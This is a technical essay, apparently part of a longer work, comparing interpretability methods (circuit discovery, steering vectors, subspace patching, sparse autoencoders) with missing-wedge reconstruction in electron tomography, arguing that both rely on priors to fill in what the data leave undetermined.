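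A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement covered which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the circuit was spread. Pairs of combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it came from a few components, mainly in late layers.

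Standardising the measure of success reduced disagreement to 59.4%. Standardising the sample of prompts reduced it by less than 0.1 percentage points, and standardising the sentence pattern by less than one point, although the study included only two patterns. When Mahale compared only the layers of equal-sized circuits, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. The figure for random circuits was 38.2%, so the searches did find something about the model.

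The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, but much of this low overlap comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, and a circuit of 10 can overlap with one of 10,000 by at most 0.1%.

Mahale argues that these circuits, unlike those in phantom specialisation, are not interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, hardly more than chance given their accuracy (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right about half the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing between two names. Low agreement between circuits that perform at chance is weak evidence about whether working circuits are interchangeable.

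The stronger evidence is that kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%, so good circuits still failed on different examples. The copying circuits may do the same. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but circuits with accuracies of 88% to 96% would agree on about 79% to 92% even if their errors were unrelated. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Circuits can perform a task equally well while making different mistakes, and those mistakes may depend on which backup connections the search removed.

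### Inputs or search?

The repeated runs on the copying task give a rough way to divide the blame. If the difference between two circuits is 1 minus their overlap, we can compare the average difference within a band with the average difference between bands:

| Pythia model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Share of the difference already present within a band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 86% |
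| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 97% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 98% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Changing the band therefore accounts for only 2% to 14% of the difference. The rest comes partly from the new words used in each run. But ACDC has no random step once the prompts and the order of testing are fixed, so it must have turned small differences between samples into large differences between circuits. Those differences hardly affected performance. Circuits' scores on prompts from another run in the same band were 99% to 102% of their scores on their own prompts. Of the connections that seemed specific to a band, 87% to 93% appeared in only one of its three runs.

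A missing wedge stretches a membrane in the same direction in two tilt series taken over the same range, so averaging them doesn't remove the stretching. But the variation within a band is closer to noise, and combining runs reduces it. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that most runs had selected, accuracy rose by about 5 points.

Some variation comes from the model itself. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small, one prompt at a time. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. With a fast approximation that many searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Better scoring can remove some of this added noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance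 in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, introduced a method whose circuits were at least as stable across samples as those from the standard approximation, and often more stable.

The part that follows the band looks more like a missing-wedge error. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Rare words are harder for the circuits in general, which explains some of the gap. A search on common words may also remove connections that rare words need, much as a limited tilt range removes some surfaces. But on subject–verb agreement, the gap reversed in four of the five models, so its direction, unlike the effect of a tilt range, could not have been predicted from the choice of inputs alone.

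Sentence patterns may matter more than word frequency. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The circuits formed two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between groups. The two-rule transformers showed a similar contrast, but the word-frequency bands did not. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model really uses different circuits for different templates, though they rely mainly on overlap rather than systematic transfer tests. The evidence is also mixed, because Méloux and colleagues found that circuits in GPT-2 Small and two Llama models overlapped more when they paraphrased prompts (0.80 on average) than when they resampled the original ones (0.56). If Wu and colleagues are right, a circuit found with one template could be accurate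 for that template and still miss most of what the model does on others.

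## Can steering and patching show which direction a model uses?

Steering and patching can show that changing an activation along some direction changes the output, but this is not enough to show that the model uses that direction. Other directions may change the output in the same way, and the intervention may put the model into a state it never reaches when it processes ordinary text.

### Two vectors with one effect

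Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the outputs by about Jv, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of each activation entry's first-order effect on each output. If n is in the null space of J, meaning Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, so adding v and adding v + n have the same first-order effect on the outputs.

Suppose an activation has two entries and the researcher observes one output, with J = (2, 1). The steering vector v = (1, 0) raises the output by 2. The vector n = (−1, 2) changes it by −2 + 2 = 0. Therefore v + n = (0, 2) also raises the output by 2, although it is perpendicular to v. So does v + 2n = (−1, 4), which points partly in the opposite direction to v. The shortest vector with this effect is (0.8, 0.4). Choosing it because it is the shortest would be an assumption, like filling the missing wedge with zeros.

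A second prompt may distinguish v from v + n, because J differs between prompts. If J = (1, 3) on the second prompt, v raises the output by 1 and v + n raises it by 6. A second output can also help, but only if it responds strongly enough. If it responds to the two entries at rates of 0 and 0.001, the effects of v and v + n on it differ by 0.002. In that case n is near-null, because a researcher who scores generated text would never notice the difference.

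If a researcher observes only one number on a single prompt, some activation directions will be invisible. But a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and there are usually many more tokens than activation entries. If the researcher records all the logits, every direction may affect at least one of them, in which case the model has no exact null space.

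### Five traits in two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the null space makes it impossible to recover a unique steering vector from a model's behaviour. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they wrote 50 pairs of prompts, such as requests for a professional email and for a text message to a friend. The steering vector v was the difference between the two prompts' activations at the middle layer, averaged over the pairs.

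They then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to v and used existing classifiers to score the trait in the model's replies. They report the difference in scores between v and the altered vector as Cohen's d (the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores) and treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, the mean size of d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Two independent batches of 100 replies would differ by about 0.11 by chance alone.

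In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted a second vector for each trait by principal component analysis. Its cosine with the first vector, v, ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores from steering with the two vectors never differed by more than about 0.25. They conclude that the success of a steering vector does not show that its direction represents the trait.

The two-dimensional example supports that conclusion in principle. The experiments support it less well, partly because a perpendicular vector can still change the output. In the example, (0, 1) is perpendicular to v and raises the output by 1.

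The size of the addition relative to v also matters, but the paper does not give the length of v. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns v by 45° if v has length 1, but by less than 6° if v has length 10, in which case similar behaviour would be unsurprising.

An appendix does use perpendicular vectors as long as v, and measures how far all the logits move. Adding such a vector moved them 85% to 105% as far as v did in Qwen and 54% to 84% as far in Llama, whereas a null vector would not have moved them at all.

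Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding a perpendicular vector to v disturbed the logits 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But the replacement moves the activation by about √2 times the length of v, while the addition moves it by the length of v. If every direction affected the logits equally, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71, and the measured ratio in Qwen was between 0.67 and 0.73.

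They suggest that random additions change the logits incoherently, without consistently strengthening or weakening any trait. This could well be true, but then the difference is present in the logits and just doesn't show up in the trait classifiers' results.

Two vectors also look equivalent if neither has much effect. The paper plots trait scores for steering strengths from 0 to 3 but gives no effect size for steering compared with no steering. This matters most for the second vector, which comes from principal component analysis. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the vector could increase or decrease the trait.

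One result points against equivalence. When Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the perpendicular test on three sets of prompts, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the familiar set. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but extra noise should make d smaller, because its denominator is the spread of the scores.

### How large is the null space?

To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions in which the activations varied appreciably. They found about 60 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama, and between 116 and 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen. They treat the rest as null and put the null share at about 94% for Llama and 86% to 88% for Qwen, but their formula gives more than 98% for Llama and about 93% for Qwen.

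This method measures which directions the activations vary in across prompts, rather than which directions affect the output. Two hundred activations can vary around their average in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's directions and 90% of Qwen's would have counted as null whatever their effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check the estimate against the Jacobian.

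They also argue that more prompts would not help, because the Jacobians for different prompts share a null space, but they assume this and do not measure it. A direct test would compute the Jacobian J on many varied prompts and average JᵀJ. For any vector n, the product of nᵀ, this average and n is the mean squared effect of n on the logits. Eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero would be the directions that hardly affect the logits on any of the prompts.

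Recording later layers would make v and v + n even easier to tell apart. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a shared vector, so n normally remains visible in that vector at the next layer. Its presence there would not show that the model uses it.

### Different vectors that do steer

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) provides firmer evidence because it compares every vector with no steering. The study used Llama-2-7B chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude. It built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they contained the answer, an instruction or worked examples. On average, vectors from all seven kinds raised the logit of the target answer relative to the alternative, and no kind was clearly best. Yet the cosine similarities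 between vectors trained on the same questions with different kinds of prompt ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

Sampling noise does not explain these differences. Vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, but with 200 to 500 examples, vectors from repeated samples of the same kind of prompt had cosine similarities above 0.99. The main comparison used 250 examples. Each kind of prompt therefore reliably produces its own vector, much as each tilt range produces its own distortion.

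The vectors may differ by null directions, or they may share a component that shifts the answer and also contain parts specific to the prompt format that hardly affect the answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured only one number per question.

Steering also moved about a third of the questions the wrong way (3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour). It worked best where the activation differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single linear direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Such behaviours may have no single direction to find.

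An informal 2024 experiment on the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat started from a vector that made the model answer in computer code. It then used an optimiser to find several hundred more vectors with the same effect, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The new vectors were about three times as long as the original, and stopped working when shortened to its length.

A single "code" direction might explain all 700 vectors. Because the vectors are perpendicular, their squared cosines with any fixed direction add up to at most 1, so each could have a cosine of about 0.04 with the "code" direction. This fits the finding that averages of the vectors still produced code when scaled back up. But in this model's 2,048 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of ±0.02 with any fixed direction. If a cosine of 0.04 were enough, roughly one in twenty random vectors of the same length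 should also make the model write code, which would be easy to check. If they don't, the model may have many routes to the same behaviour, or the long vectors may be forcing it into unusual states.

### Patching a direction the model does not use

Subspace patching is a form of activation patching that takes the part of an activation along a chosen direction v from one run and uses it to replace the same part in a second run. If v has length 1, and the activations from the first and second runs have dot products p and q with v, the patch adds (p − q)v to the second activation.

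Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can succeed along a direction that plays no part in the normal computation, so patching may be a less precise test of what a direction does than it appears. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x.

| Hidden value | Varies with the input? | Affects the output? | Role |
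|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Yes | No | Disconnected |
| h₂ | No | Yes | Dormant |
| h₃ | Yes | Yes | Carries the signal |

Suppose a researcher patches from the input 5 into the input 1. Patching h₃ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. The researcher could instead patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂. The dot products with this direction are 5/√2 for the input 5 and 1/√2 for the input 1, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

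The mixed direction works only because it combines h₁, which differs between the two inputs, with h₂, which affects the output. The dormant value, h₂, also shows a flaw in estimating a null space from the variation in activations. That method would classify h₂ as null, although the output is more sensitive to it than to anything else.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using a task of completing sentences about John and Mary. They used an optimiser to find a direction in the hidden units of one MLP block. Patching along this direction made the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. The block turns 3,072 hidden units into 768 outputs, so its hidden activations have an exact null space of at least 2,304 dimensions.

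Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. With the null part of the direction removed, the reduction was only 13.5%. Replacing the block's entire activation increased the preference by 8%. Patching along a direction in the shared vector reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average. Without its null part, that direction still reduced the preference by 127.5%. Replacing the whole shared vector reduced it by 123.6%.

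Makelov and colleagues had to use a looser definition of "null" for the shared vector. They found no direction in it that leaves all later components unaffected, so they removed the part that doesn't affect three attention heads important for this task. Researchers usually apply steering vectors to the shared vector, so this is some evidence that the null space relevant to steering is only approximate, though the later components could still respond very weakly to many directions.

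### Does the test reject correct directions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the null part would also condemn a direction that is plainly correct. Their example is h₃ in the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and a direction is null if its dot product with them is zero. This splits h₃ into two parts:

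(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first part is null. Patching from 5 into 1 along the second part alone gives an output of 1.8, so the correct direction keeps only 20% of its effect.

That figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length, but the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the parts, and say this makes the problem worse. In this example, however, rescaling removes the problem. Patching along (0, 2, 1)/√5 adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output is the full 5.

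The test fails to identify the false direction with or without rescaling. The toy network's output depends on a single direction, so once the null part is removed, the false direction also rescales to (0, 2, 1)/√5 and also gives 5. Without rescaling, the false direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct one.

This check is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions remain after the null part is removed, so a direction can fail. Even so, replacing a whole component is more convincing. If h₁ and h₂ belong to one component and h₃ to another, replacing the first component gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Replacing the second changes the output to 5. In GPT-2, the MLP block behaved like the first component.

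This check assumes that the division of the network into components is meaningful. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in rotated coordinates, the false direction in their toy network takes the place of the correct one. The MLP block might also contain two contributions that normally cancel. Replacing everything would then hide both, while patching one direction would reveal one of them. Wu and colleagues describe the toy network this way, as computing x − x + x, and would regard such structure in a real model as a discovery rather than an illusion. Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is probably uncommon. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions don't depend on anything the block has learned.

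Wu and colleagues also question the evidence that false directions are common in practice. Patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the shared vector. A similar experiment on facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. These criticisms are fair, but the toy example still shows that a successful patch does not prove that the model uses the patched direction. The reply also shows that a large null part does not prove that the model doesn't use the direction.

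### Activations that no prompt produces

Every input to the toy network gives hidden values of the form (x, 0, x). The false patch produced (3, 2, 1) and the correct one produced (1, 0, 5), and no input can produce either state.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common intervention methods shift activations away from their natural distribution. They consider this harmless for many purposes if the shift lies in the null space of the later computation. The shift can be harmful if it switches on units that are silent for natural inputs.

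They illustrate the danger with a network of three ReLU units whose summed output is positive for class A and zero for class B. Each class has two examples. Adding the class A mean minus the class B mean to either B example makes the output positive, so the steering appears to work. But for one of the B examples, the entire output comes from a unit that is inactive on all four natural examples. Someone who checked only the output would conclude that the steering vector captures how the network recognises class A.

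Grant and colleagues reduced the shift by penalising patched activations that lie far from natural ones with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the shift without making the patches less accurate. They caution that a smaller shift lowers the risk of activating silent units but doesn't remove it.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, for a transformer with smooth activation functions, random initial weights and a finite amount of training, the probability that a steered activation exactly equals one produced by any prompt is zero. The set of possible prompts is countable, so the activations they produce are a countable set of points in a continuous space. The result holds for random steering vectors and for differences between averages. If someone chooses a vector to force a match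 at one token, the match almost surely breaks at the next.

The theorem is only about exact equality, so it doesn't show that steering produces unusual activations. Without rounding, even an activation moved by a billionth of its length would almost surely miss every point too. The theorem does not cover the rounding that real computers do.

In three models of roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, Mishra and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary at each position of a prompt and compared the resulting activations with a target. When the target came from an unsteered run, the search recovered the original prompt exactly. When it came from a steered run, no token matched even at the first position. Steering had moved the activations well away from those of the original prompt, but the original token was usually still the nearest, even under strong steering.

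The search used only ten prompts for each of two steering vectors and considered only replacements of the same length, so a longer prompt might come closer. But if the pattern holds, much of what steering shows is how the later layers respond to activations that ordinary text does not produce.

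## How do tomographers fill in the missing data, and when does this mislead?

Tomographers fill the missing wedge by making assumptions about the specimen. Good assumptions can restore surfaces that the tilt series did not record, but wrong ones can produce a false image that looks sharp and plausible and fits every measurement.

### Penalising unlikely objects

Many methods look for the image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

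‖Ax − b‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures how far the projections of the image, Ax, are from the recorded data, b. The penalty R(x) is large for objects that are unlikely under the prior, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Null-space patterns don't change the first term, so the penalty alone determines how much of them appears in the image, however small λ is.

An image of four pixels shows how much can depend on the penalty. Suppose one view gives the total density of each row, another gives the total of each column, and all four totals are 1. Every image that fits has the densities a and 1 − a in its top row, and 1 − a and a in its bottom row, for some number a. Four common priors lead to different values of a:

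| Prior | Values of a | Objects it suits | Effect if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative densities | Anything from 0 to 1 | Dense objects on an empty background | Real dips below the background level disappear |
| Known size (here, only the top-left and bottom-right pixels are filled) | 1 | A single molecule of known weight | Anything outside the allowed region disappears |
| Low total variation (few changes between neighbouring pixels) | 1/2 | Uniform regions with sharp edges | Fine texture turns into flat patches |
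| Only the densities 0 and 1 | 0 or 1 | Particles of one pure material | Intermediate densities become solid or empty |

Suppose the object has two particles, in the top-left and bottom-right pixels. Minimising total variation then gives a uniform grey square. If the object is instead a uniform grey square, allowing only two densities gives two particles. Both wrong answers fit the data perfectly, so checking the fit would not expose either mistake. A wrong prior causes a misfit only if it rules out every image that matches the data. Here, that would happen if the object were assumed to lie entirely in the top row.

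*LoTToR* (Zhai, Lei et al., 2020) reconstructs single molecules by requiring non-negative density and using the molecule's known size. The software blurs the initial reconstruction to make a mask with two to four times the volume expected from the molecule's weight. It sets negative densities and everything outside the mask to zero, then takes the Fourier transform and restores the measured waves to their recorded values. After 1,000 repetitions of these steps, the wedge contains values that roughly satisfy all the constraints. The first mask is likely to be too tall because it comes from an elongated reconstruction, so the researchers make a new mask from the improved image and start again, usually for five rounds in total.

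These priors are less useful inside cells. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Isotropic reconstruction for electron tomography with deep learning*, point out that non-negativity and a flat background carry little information, and that the space between cell structures is not always uniform. According to Brosset, del Pozo Bueno and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Deep Image Prior for Sparse-View and Limited-Angle Electron Tomography*, total variation gives reliable results for tilts up to about ±70°, but neither it nor a discrete-density prior compensates for a severe missing wedge.

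### Learning from rotated copies

A cell often contains many copies of the same structure at different orientations, and the wedge hides different waves in each copy. IsoNet, the software that Liu, Zhang and colleagues introduced, uses this to train a network without ever seeing a complete specimen:

1. Cut the tomogram into cubes, often 64 or 96 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) across, and rotate each one to 20 orientations. The original missing wedge rotates with the cube.
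2. Remove a second wedge from each rotated cube.
3. Train a network to restore what the second wedge removed.
4. Apply the network to the unrotated cubes and put its output into the original wedge, leaving the measured waves unchanged.
5. Repeat with the filled cubes, usually 10 to 20 times.

In tomograms of HIV particles, gold beads that had looked like crosses became round, and the tops and bottoms of the particles appeared. The beads are a useful check because their true shape is known.

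After the first round, IsoNet's training targets include the network's own earlier output. Liu and colleagues report that errors did not build up, and they attribute this to keeping the measured waves fixed, but doing so cannot correct a mistake inside the wedge.

*A Deep Learning Method for Simultaneous Denoising and Missing Wedge Reconstruction* (Wiedemann and Heckel, 2023) describes a similar method, DeepDeWedge, which avoids this problem by scoring the network's output without the part of the target that lies in its original wedge. The method also splits the tilt series into two sets with independent noise and trains the network to predict one set from the other, so that the network learns to remove noise.

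They prove that, in an idealised setting, this training has the same best answer as training on the true structure. The proof assumes that there are many views of one structure, with wedges at random positions, and that the original and added wedges do not overlap. In three dimensions the wedges nearly always overlap, because each contains a plane through the centre of Fourier space, and two such planes meet in a line. A training pair provides no training signal for waves in the overlap, though pairs with other orientations may.

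The problem is more serious when a structure has no copies at other orientations. In a tomogram of ribosomes, IsoNet revealed a horizontal carbon layer that was invisible in the original reconstruction. If such a layer were perfectly flat and uniform, all its waves would lie in the missing wedge. The layer's texture and the ribosomes attached to it could have revealed its position, but the measurements are poor evidence that it is continuous.

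Wiedemann and Heckel acknowledge that the network fills the wedge from a learned prior and that the original information is permanently lost. They advise particular caution with thin membranes perpendicular to the beam and recommend comparing the result with ordinary filtered back-projection. In their tests, large structures such as vesicles were harder to restore than proteins or microtubules, possibly because a small cube doesn't contain the whole structure.

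Newer methods have improved the results but still rely on priors. *IsoNet2 determines cellular structures at submolecular resolution without averaging* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports detail of about 20 ångströms, compared with about 30 inside the wedge for the original IsoNet. *CryoLVM* (2026) outperformed IsoNet on simulated missing wedges. Its network learned from a collection of existing density maps, so it depends on the new specimen resembling them.

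### Networks fitted to one tilt series

Some recent methods need no training examples. *Missing Wedge Inpainting and Joint Alignment in Electron Tomography* (Lim, Casert and colleagues, 2025) uses an implicit neural representation, a network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns the density there. The software adds up these densities along each beam and adjusts the network until the totals match the recorded images. Such a network fits some shapes more readily than others, and this bias acts as the prior.

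The simulated test object was a thin membrane around several solid shapes. With 20° of tilt missing, the new method scored 0.985 on a measure of similarity to the true object, where 1 is a perfect match. A standard iterative method that only fits the data scored 0.972. The new method reproduced the internal shapes accurately with up to 100° missing, but when the missing range was large, the membrane still had gaps along the missing direction.

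A deep image prior also starts with an untrained network. Its input is a fixed pattern of random noise, and the software adjusts the network until the projections of its output match the data. Brosset and colleagues added a total variation penalty and tested the method on simulated particles, most of them round. They compared it with a network that they had trained on 500 similar images. With tilts from −90° to +90°, the particles had a mean area of 60.7 pixels. The narrower ranges gave these areas:

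| Method | Mean area at ±60° | Mean area at ±30° |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the data alone | 70.9 | 103.5 |
| Total variation | 69.0 | 96.3 |
| Trained network | 63.2 | 58.0 |
| Deep image prior with total variation | 63.3 | 73.1 |

Both networks were much more accurate than the classical methods. But at ±30° the trained network made the particles slightly too small, whereas a missing wedge normally makes them too large. Once a learned prior has filled the wedge, we can no longer predict the direction of the error from the tilt range.

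Brosset and colleagues go too far in saying that the deep image prior imposes no assumptions, because both the network's design and the total variation penalty favour some images over others. They also did not test the effect of noise, which is strong in images of frozen specimens.

### How training extends what a method can recover

Classical methods have to work for a very wide range of objects, but a trained network only has to work for objects like its training examples. *Robustness of data-driven approaches in limited angle tomography* uses this difference to explain why networks can restore invisible edges. For any object, the data stably determine the waves in the measured region. The paper proves that the stable region is wider if every object in a data set has enough of its total strength within that wider region. A number N describes how demanding the data set is, and a larger N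 means that more of an object's strength may lie outside the wider region.

However, the guaranteed gain is tiny, because the proof requires the extra angle on each side to be less than 1/(256πN⁴) radians. This is about 0.03° for the paper's test images, where N is 1.2. In the experiments, a network trained on images of ellipses removed most artefacts with 60° to 100° of angles missing. The theorem shows that the recoverable region depends on the data set, but it guarantees only a very small part of the recovery seen in the experiments.

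The network also had limits that roughly fit the theory. It reconstructed some thin ellipses poorly when most of their edges were invisible. When the researchers tested it on discs of increasing size, which raises N, the artefacts eventually returned. But it reconstructed two squares well, even though its training images contained only ellipses.

Another experiment removed the network's nonlinear steps. The remaining network could only multiply each wave by a fixed number, so it restored nothing in the wedge, where the missing waves are set to zero. To fill the wedge, a network has to use relationships between measured and missing waves, such as the tendency of two curved sides to belong to a complete ellipse.

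### Separating measured errors from invented detail

*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) splits an image into a part that the data determine stably and a part in the null space or near-null space. In the four-pixel example, the measured part is a grey square with density 1/2 everywhere, and the null-space part is a chequerboard of +1 and −1 multiplied by (*a* − 1/2).

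They then make a hallucination map of each part. For the measured part, the map compares the reconstruction with a stable solution computed directly from the data. For the null-space part, it compares the reconstruction with the true object, so they can make this map only when they know that object, as in a simulation.

The null-space map also doesn't show complete omissions. It counts an error at a pixel only if the reconstruction's null-space part is nonzero there. If the true object is two particles and the reconstruction is a grey square, the map is blank. This rule fits the usual meaning of a hallucination as something added, but a blank map doesn't mean the image is correct.

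Bhadra and colleagues tested the maps on simulated MRI scans with two-thirds of the data missing. They trained a network on 2,500 images of adult brains. On new adult images, the network made smaller null-space errors than total variation or a deep image prior, both of which smoothed away fine structures. On brain scans of children with epilepsy, its errors were about as large as those of the other methods, and it added false structures. The children's scans also came from different machines, so anatomy may not be the only cause.

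### A vesicle with a gap

Suppose two vesicles are identical except that one is closed and the other has a real gap at the top, where the membrane would be horizontal. Let q be the strength of the membrane there, so q is 1 for the closed vesicle and 0 for the other. This part of the membrane is almost invisible, so suppose the gap changes the data by only 0.01.

A method that reconstructs both vesicles correctly must turn a difference of 0.01 in the data into a difference of 1 in the image. It amplifies some changes 100 times, so noise of size 0.01 could make a gap appear or disappear in the reconstruction. A method that always returns a closed vesicle is stable but misses every real gap. One that always returns q = 1/2 is also stable, but it is wrong about both vesicles.

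*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this argument ("kernel" is another word for null space). Suppose a method reconstructs two objects with errors below η, and their measurements differ by at most η. If the objects are a distance d apart, their reconstructions must be at least d − 2η apart, so the method turns a change of at most η in the data into a change of at least d − 2η in the image.

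In their example, the two objects are the same medical image with and without a small tumour. The tumour changes the image by 0.4 but the measurements by only 0.005566. If a network reconstructs both images to within 0.005566, it must amplify the change in the measurements about 70 times. Gottschling and colleagues trained a network on both images, and found small disturbances that made it add the tumour to one and remove it from the other. A classical method based on sparsity was stable but never showed the tumour.

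Requiring the reconstruction to match the data does not solve the problem, because a network that reconstructs both objects perfectly already meets that requirement. Random noise can also trigger the instability, without a carefully designed disturbance. When Gottschling and colleagues tried 100 random noise patterns on a medical imaging network, the worst one produced a false dark area. However, the theorem doesn't show how common such cases are, and many networks work well on ordinary data.

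A prior avoids the instability if it rules out one of the two objects. If real vesicles never have gaps, a method that always returns a closed vesicle is correct. The stability theorem for data sets does not guarantee that a network can tell the two vesicles apart, because both may satisfy the theorem's condition even though the difference between them, a small horizontal patch of membrane, does not.

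### What repeated reconstructions can reveal

Some methods can produce many reconstructions from the same data, and differences between the reconstructions suggest where the image is uncertain. *Advanced Brain Tissue Imaging via Data-Consistent Diffusion Priors in Laminographic X-Ray Nanoimaging* (Fang, Levitan and colleagues, 2026) did this for flat slices of mouse brain. In laminography, the specimen turns about a tilted axis, which leaves a missing cone in Fourier space instead of a wedge.

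The LUCID method uses diffusion models, networks trained to turn random noise into realistic images step by step. The training images came from nine complete tomograms of mouse brain. During reconstruction, the software alternates between removing noise and adjusting the image to match the X-ray data. Different starting noise gives different reconstructions.

Fang and colleagues ran LUCID 20 times on simulated data from a tenth tomogram and calculated the standard deviation at each voxel. The standard deviation was highest in places affected by the missing cone and much lower at well-measured boundaries. A high standard deviation therefore shows where the diffusion models, rather than the data, determine much of the image.

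It is less clear how much of the missing information LUCID recovered. One reported figure implies that it restored 10% of the true energy (squared wave strength) inside the cone, but another implies 49%. The wave strengths in the cone had a similarity score of 0.87 to the true strengths, but this score ignores the waves' offsets, which determine where features appear. An unrelated random texture with the same average strength at each position in Fourier space would score about 0.79. Better evidence is that the error in the image itself was about 20% lower than with an iterative method that only fitted the data.

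Low spread is weaker evidence than high spread, because every run uses the same prior. Suppose that, under the prior learned from the training images, 1% of vesicles have a gap at the top, and the data contain no information about whether a given vesicle has one. Even if the software samples perfectly from this prior, there is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that all 20 runs show a closed vesicle, whether or not the real one has a gap. If the training images contained no gaps, the runs might never show one.

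Agreement between separately trained networks can have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues estimated IsoNet's resolution inside the wedge by training two networks on separate halves of the cubes and comparing their output. The comparison can expose detail that comes from noise in one half, but both networks assume that structures recur at other orientations, and they could agree because of that assumption. Sparse autoencoders trained with the same sparsity penalty could likewise agree because of the penalty.

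Different methods may also share a prior in less obvious ways. *Localized Supervised Learning for Cryo-ET Reconstruction* (2025) trains small networks on reconstructions from self-supervised methods, so the small networks may reproduce errors in those reconstructions. The two networks that Brosset and colleagues compared are more independent, because only one had training examples. On real platinum particles with tilts limited to ±30°, they gave mean diameters of 4.65 and 4.80 nanometres. This agreement makes a large error in the average size less likely, but both methods could still be biased towards compact, rounded shapes.

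A more informative test is to change the prior deliberately. For the vesicle, a researcher could train one network on closed vesicles and another on a mixture in which gaps occur at every position. If both reconstructions fit the data but only one shows a gap, the tilt series is not enough to determine whether the vesicle has one.

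## Do sparse autoencoders recover a model's features or impose them?

Sparse autoencoders do both. They recover structure that is present in a model's activations, but the built-in assumption that only a few features are active at once often determines how they divide that structure into separate directions. This assumption is a prior, like those used to fill the missing wedge in a tomogram.

### Equations and loss

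For an activation h, the original type of sparse autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c. Each entry of z is a latent. A latent has its own direction, which is a column of D with length 1, and its value is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction ĥ. Researchers often call latents "features", but here a feature is something the model itself represents, which a latent may or may not match. Training minimises the average of

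‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over many activations, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' values. This has the same form as ‖Ax − b‖² + λR(x) in tomography, with a term for misfit and a penalty. A newer type, TopK, has no penalty. It keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

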